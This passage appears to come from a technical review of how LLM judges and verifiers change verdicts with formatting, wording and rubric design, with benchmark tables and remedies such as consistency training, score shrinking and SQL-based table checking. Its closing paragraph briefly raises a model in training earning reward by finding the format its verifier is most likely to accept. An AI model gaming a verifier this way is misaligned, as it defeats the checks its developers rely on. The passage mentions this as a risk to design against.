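> risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

A single extreme value is enough to raise the risk sharply. In one comparison from the website Chatbot Arena, the judges unanimously chose the answer that people had voted against. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable (0.65 and 0.48), but sensitivity was close to 1, so the risk was 0.97 and SCUR marked the verdict for human review.

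The table shows how often the panel's majority verdict was wrong, first on all test items and then on the half that each method rated safest. The simpler method uses only the uncertainty in the panel's average probability.

| Benchmark | All verdicts | Safest half, simpler method | Safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented information) | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
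| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (mixed prompts) | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR did best on every benchmark, but the simpler method achieved most of the improvement. On HaluEval, the benchmark closest to fact-checking, the two methods performed almost equally well. SCUR had no sensitivity measurement for HaluEval or MMLU, so its gains there came from its other two parts. Each LLMEval² trial used only 40 test items.

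The method never changed an answer's format, though a format change could easily serve as another sensitivity test. The method needs a panel of judges and access to their probabilities. For LLMBar, five judges each assessed every item under six conditions, or 30 calls per item. About one in five of the "safest" Chatbot Arena verdicts was still wrong.

### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

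An instruction such as "ignore formatting and judge only the content" takes almost no effort to add. Soumik also recommends this, again without testing it. Asking judges to reason step by step did reduce their preference for Markdown.

The closest controlled test concerns wording rather than layout. Ji and colleagues trained an extra model that identifies the style of a research idea and gives the judge an instruction, such as not to reward elaborate language, without changing the judge itself. When a strong idea in plain language competed with a weak one in persuasive language, the judges scored the strong idea higher 90% of the time with the extra model and 55% without it.

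That result suggests that judges can discount a style once something points it out. But the extra model has to recognise the style first, and it may miss one it wasn't trained on. It would need new training to recognise tables or triples.

Many developers use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, to keep a judge's attention on content. But a rubric can introduce problems of its own:

- In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing only the order in which the rubric listed the possible scores changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. The study's method puts each score in every position equally often over several runs, which takes more calls.
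- *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric alone, without the answer, could predict a judge's output. Some of this is to be expected, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.
- The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics help on reasoning tasks but do harm on coding tasks when they include irrelevant criteria. It also describes judges that passed wrong answers from their own model family up to 50% of the time, even with objective criteria.

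A test of whether it helps to tell a judge to ignore formatting needs a control, such as an instruction of similar length that doesn't mention formatting. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that rewording an instruction can change verdicts by itself. The test should also include pairs in which the better-formatted answer is the better one, because a judge could respond to the instruction by marking down every list.

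### Training on rewritten answers

Training can teach a verifier directly that two versions of a text deserve the same verdict. Wu and colleagues did this for a reward model. They had Llama 3-70B paraphrase each answer in the training data, then added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. For an answer y with paraphrase y′ and a human score s, training minimizes

> (r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

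where r is the reward model's score. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards consistency. Without the first part, the model could satisfy the second by giving everything the same score. The weight α sets the balance, and Wu and colleagues used 10.

They tested the model on 28 kinds of change to the question or the answers. Paraphrasing was the only kind it had seen in training. The others included typos, extra quotation marks, compressed Python code and the swapped styles of mathematical answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the reward model lost when the text changed, with and without consistency training.

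| Subject | Paraphrases: ordinary | Paraphrases: consistency | Other changes: ordinary | Other changes: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 |

The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar changes shrank in every subject, even where the loss on paraphrases barely moved. However, some of this improvement is only apparent, because the new model was less accurate on unchanged text. On difficult chat, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on unchanged text and rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on changed text, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from the lower accuracy on unchanged text. On safety, accuracy fell on both unchanged text (from 84.6% to 78.9%) and changed text (from 75.3% to 73.1%).

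The penalty and the extra data both helped. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, the loss from other changes in chat fell to 12.7 points. With the penalty, it fell to 8.3. Kang and colleagues trained a model on eight layouts without such a penalty and saw no gain in consistency on 32 new ones. The lack of a penalty may help explain this, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the task.

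The more robust reward model also chose better answers, according to a Llama judge. The judge preferred the robust model's results to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of cases when each model picked the best of 64 answers or supplied answers for training a chatbot. The judge may itself prefer certain formats.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the benchmark to compare another training method, CROME, with two alternatives on models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The original benchmark doesn't include changes from a sentence to a triple or a table, so training on paraphrases may not help with those. Another approach, LoGIST, gives equivalent statements a shared description of their logic. All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so they can't be used on most commercial models.

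### Shrinking the scores

If a judge's sensitivity to format can't be removed, a developer can make its scores reflect it. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure how far a judge's scores typically move when the formatting changes. They call this Δ. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add a little random noise. The aim is a guarantee that a format change will move a score by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. The guarantee requires

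> τ > Δ√(2/δ)

For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Δ has to be below about 0.035. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and a format change typically moves a score by 0.35 points. The scores would have to shrink to a tenth of their range, so that 1 becomes 2.8 and 5 becomes 3.2. The guarantee would then be true but uninformative, because even replacing the worst answer with the best would move the score by only 0.4 before noise is added, which is less than 0.5.

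The shrinking provides the guarantee. The mathematics sets only an upper limit on the noise, and Feuer and colleagues note that less noise makes the scores more useful. In their tests with four older judges, the adjusted scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. These correlations measure how much of the original ranking was preserved, but they don't establish whether that ranking was correct.

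The method also does little for yes-or-no verdicts. If a verifier accepts claims that score above 0.5, shrinking every score towards 0.5 doesn't change which claims it accepts. The guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the developer measured, or others with no larger effect.

### Letting a program do the checking

When a claim can be settled by calculation, a model can write a database query or Python code to compute the answer. Once a table is loaded into a database, it no longer matters whether it was originally HTML or CSV.

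*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compared this with ordinary prompting on four sets of claims about tables. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Public health | Scientific papers (SciTab) | Wikipedia (TabFact) | Scientific tables (MMSci) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 84.4% | 52.9% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 66.4% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
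| Database queries | 87.8% | 61.5% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Python | 85.6% | 58.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% |

Both tools beat an immediate verdict by about 20 percentage points on TabFact and MMSci, but by only 1 to 9 points on the other two datasets. Compared with written reasoning, they did slightly better on TabFact and MMSci and clearly worse on SciTab.

The results also depended on the instructions. When software rewrote the instructions using 100 training examples, accuracy with Python on SciTab rose from 58.0% to 69.2%. Another automatic rewrite lowered accuracy with database queries on TabFact from 83.8% to 75.5% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. So a model can still be sensitive to its instructions when the calculation is done outside it. The study didn't test whether rewording a claim changed the verdict.

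A simple example shows how the translation can go wrong. Take the claim "Marie Curie received a smaller share of the 1903 prize than Henri Becquerel" and a table that lists their shares as 1/4 and 1/2. A model might write this query:

```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT Share FROM prize WHERE Laureate = 'Marie Curie')
  < (SELECT Share FROM prize WHERE Laureate = 'Henri Becquerel');
```

If the database stores the shares as text, it compares them character by character. Since "4" comes after "2", it treats "1/4" as larger than "1/2" and reports that the claim is false. Storing the shares as 0.25 and 0.5 fixes the problem. The claim's wording can also cause an error. If the claim refers to "Madame Curie" and the model copies that name into the query, the database finds no matching row. A poorly designed system might treat the empty result as "false" when it should try again or return "not enough information".

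A person can read and correct a query, unlike a model's internal judgment. But checking a claim with a query works only when the data contain the answer and the claim is precise enough to check by calculation.

### A test protocol

None of these remedies is reliable enough to adopt without testing it on the verifier in question. A developer could run the following test with and without the remedy:

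1. Collect true and false claims with known answers, including many close calls. With 1,000 claims, a flip rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 100 claims, the margin is about 4 points.
2. Write each claim in every format, using fixed templates where possible, and have people check that the versions are equivalent.
3. Add versions that deliberately change the correct verdict. A verifier that ignores every change will look perfectly consistent.
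4. Run every version at least five times with the same model, instruction and settings, to measure the noise floor in each format. For 1,000 claims in five formats, that takes 25,000 calls.
5. Report accuracy on true and false claims separately for each format. Count refusals and unreadable replies separately too.
6. Report the flip rate for each pair of formats, divided by direction.
7. Keep at least one format out of the development of the remedy, and use it only in the final test.

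The third step matters because a verifier's verdicts can be stable without being accurate. When Dev and colleagues rewrote FORTRESS answers so that the correct verdict reversed, four judges were right only 50% of the time on average, compared with at least 72% when only the layout changed. Each of these tests used about ten texts, so the gap is uncertain.

Unreadable replies need a fixed rule as well. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their software recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't save the replies, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

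Dividing the flips by direction shows what kind of problem a verifier has. Suppose it judges 500 true and 500 false claims, first as sentences and then as tables, and 80 verdicts change:

| Change from sentence to table | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, then accepted | 15 | 30 |
| Accepted, then rejected | 25 | 10 |

The table format led to 45 new acceptances and 35 new rejections. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost a third of the time, so there is no clear sign that the verifier is biased towards accepting tables. But 55 of the changes went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, a split that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. This verifier is less accurate on tables, and converting its claims to sentences would probably help. If nearly all the changes had been new acceptances, a bias towards accepting tables would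 be the likelier cause.

Finally, the developer should decide before the test what to do when the verdict changes with the format. The right rule depends on which mistakes would do the most harm. A system that filters a dataset could discard any statement that fails in one format, though this would remove some true ones. A system that rewards a model in training could withhold the reward unless every format passes, so that the model can't earn it by finding the one format the verifier is most likely to accept. A fact-checker whose verdicts people will act on should send the claim to a person and show them both verdicts.
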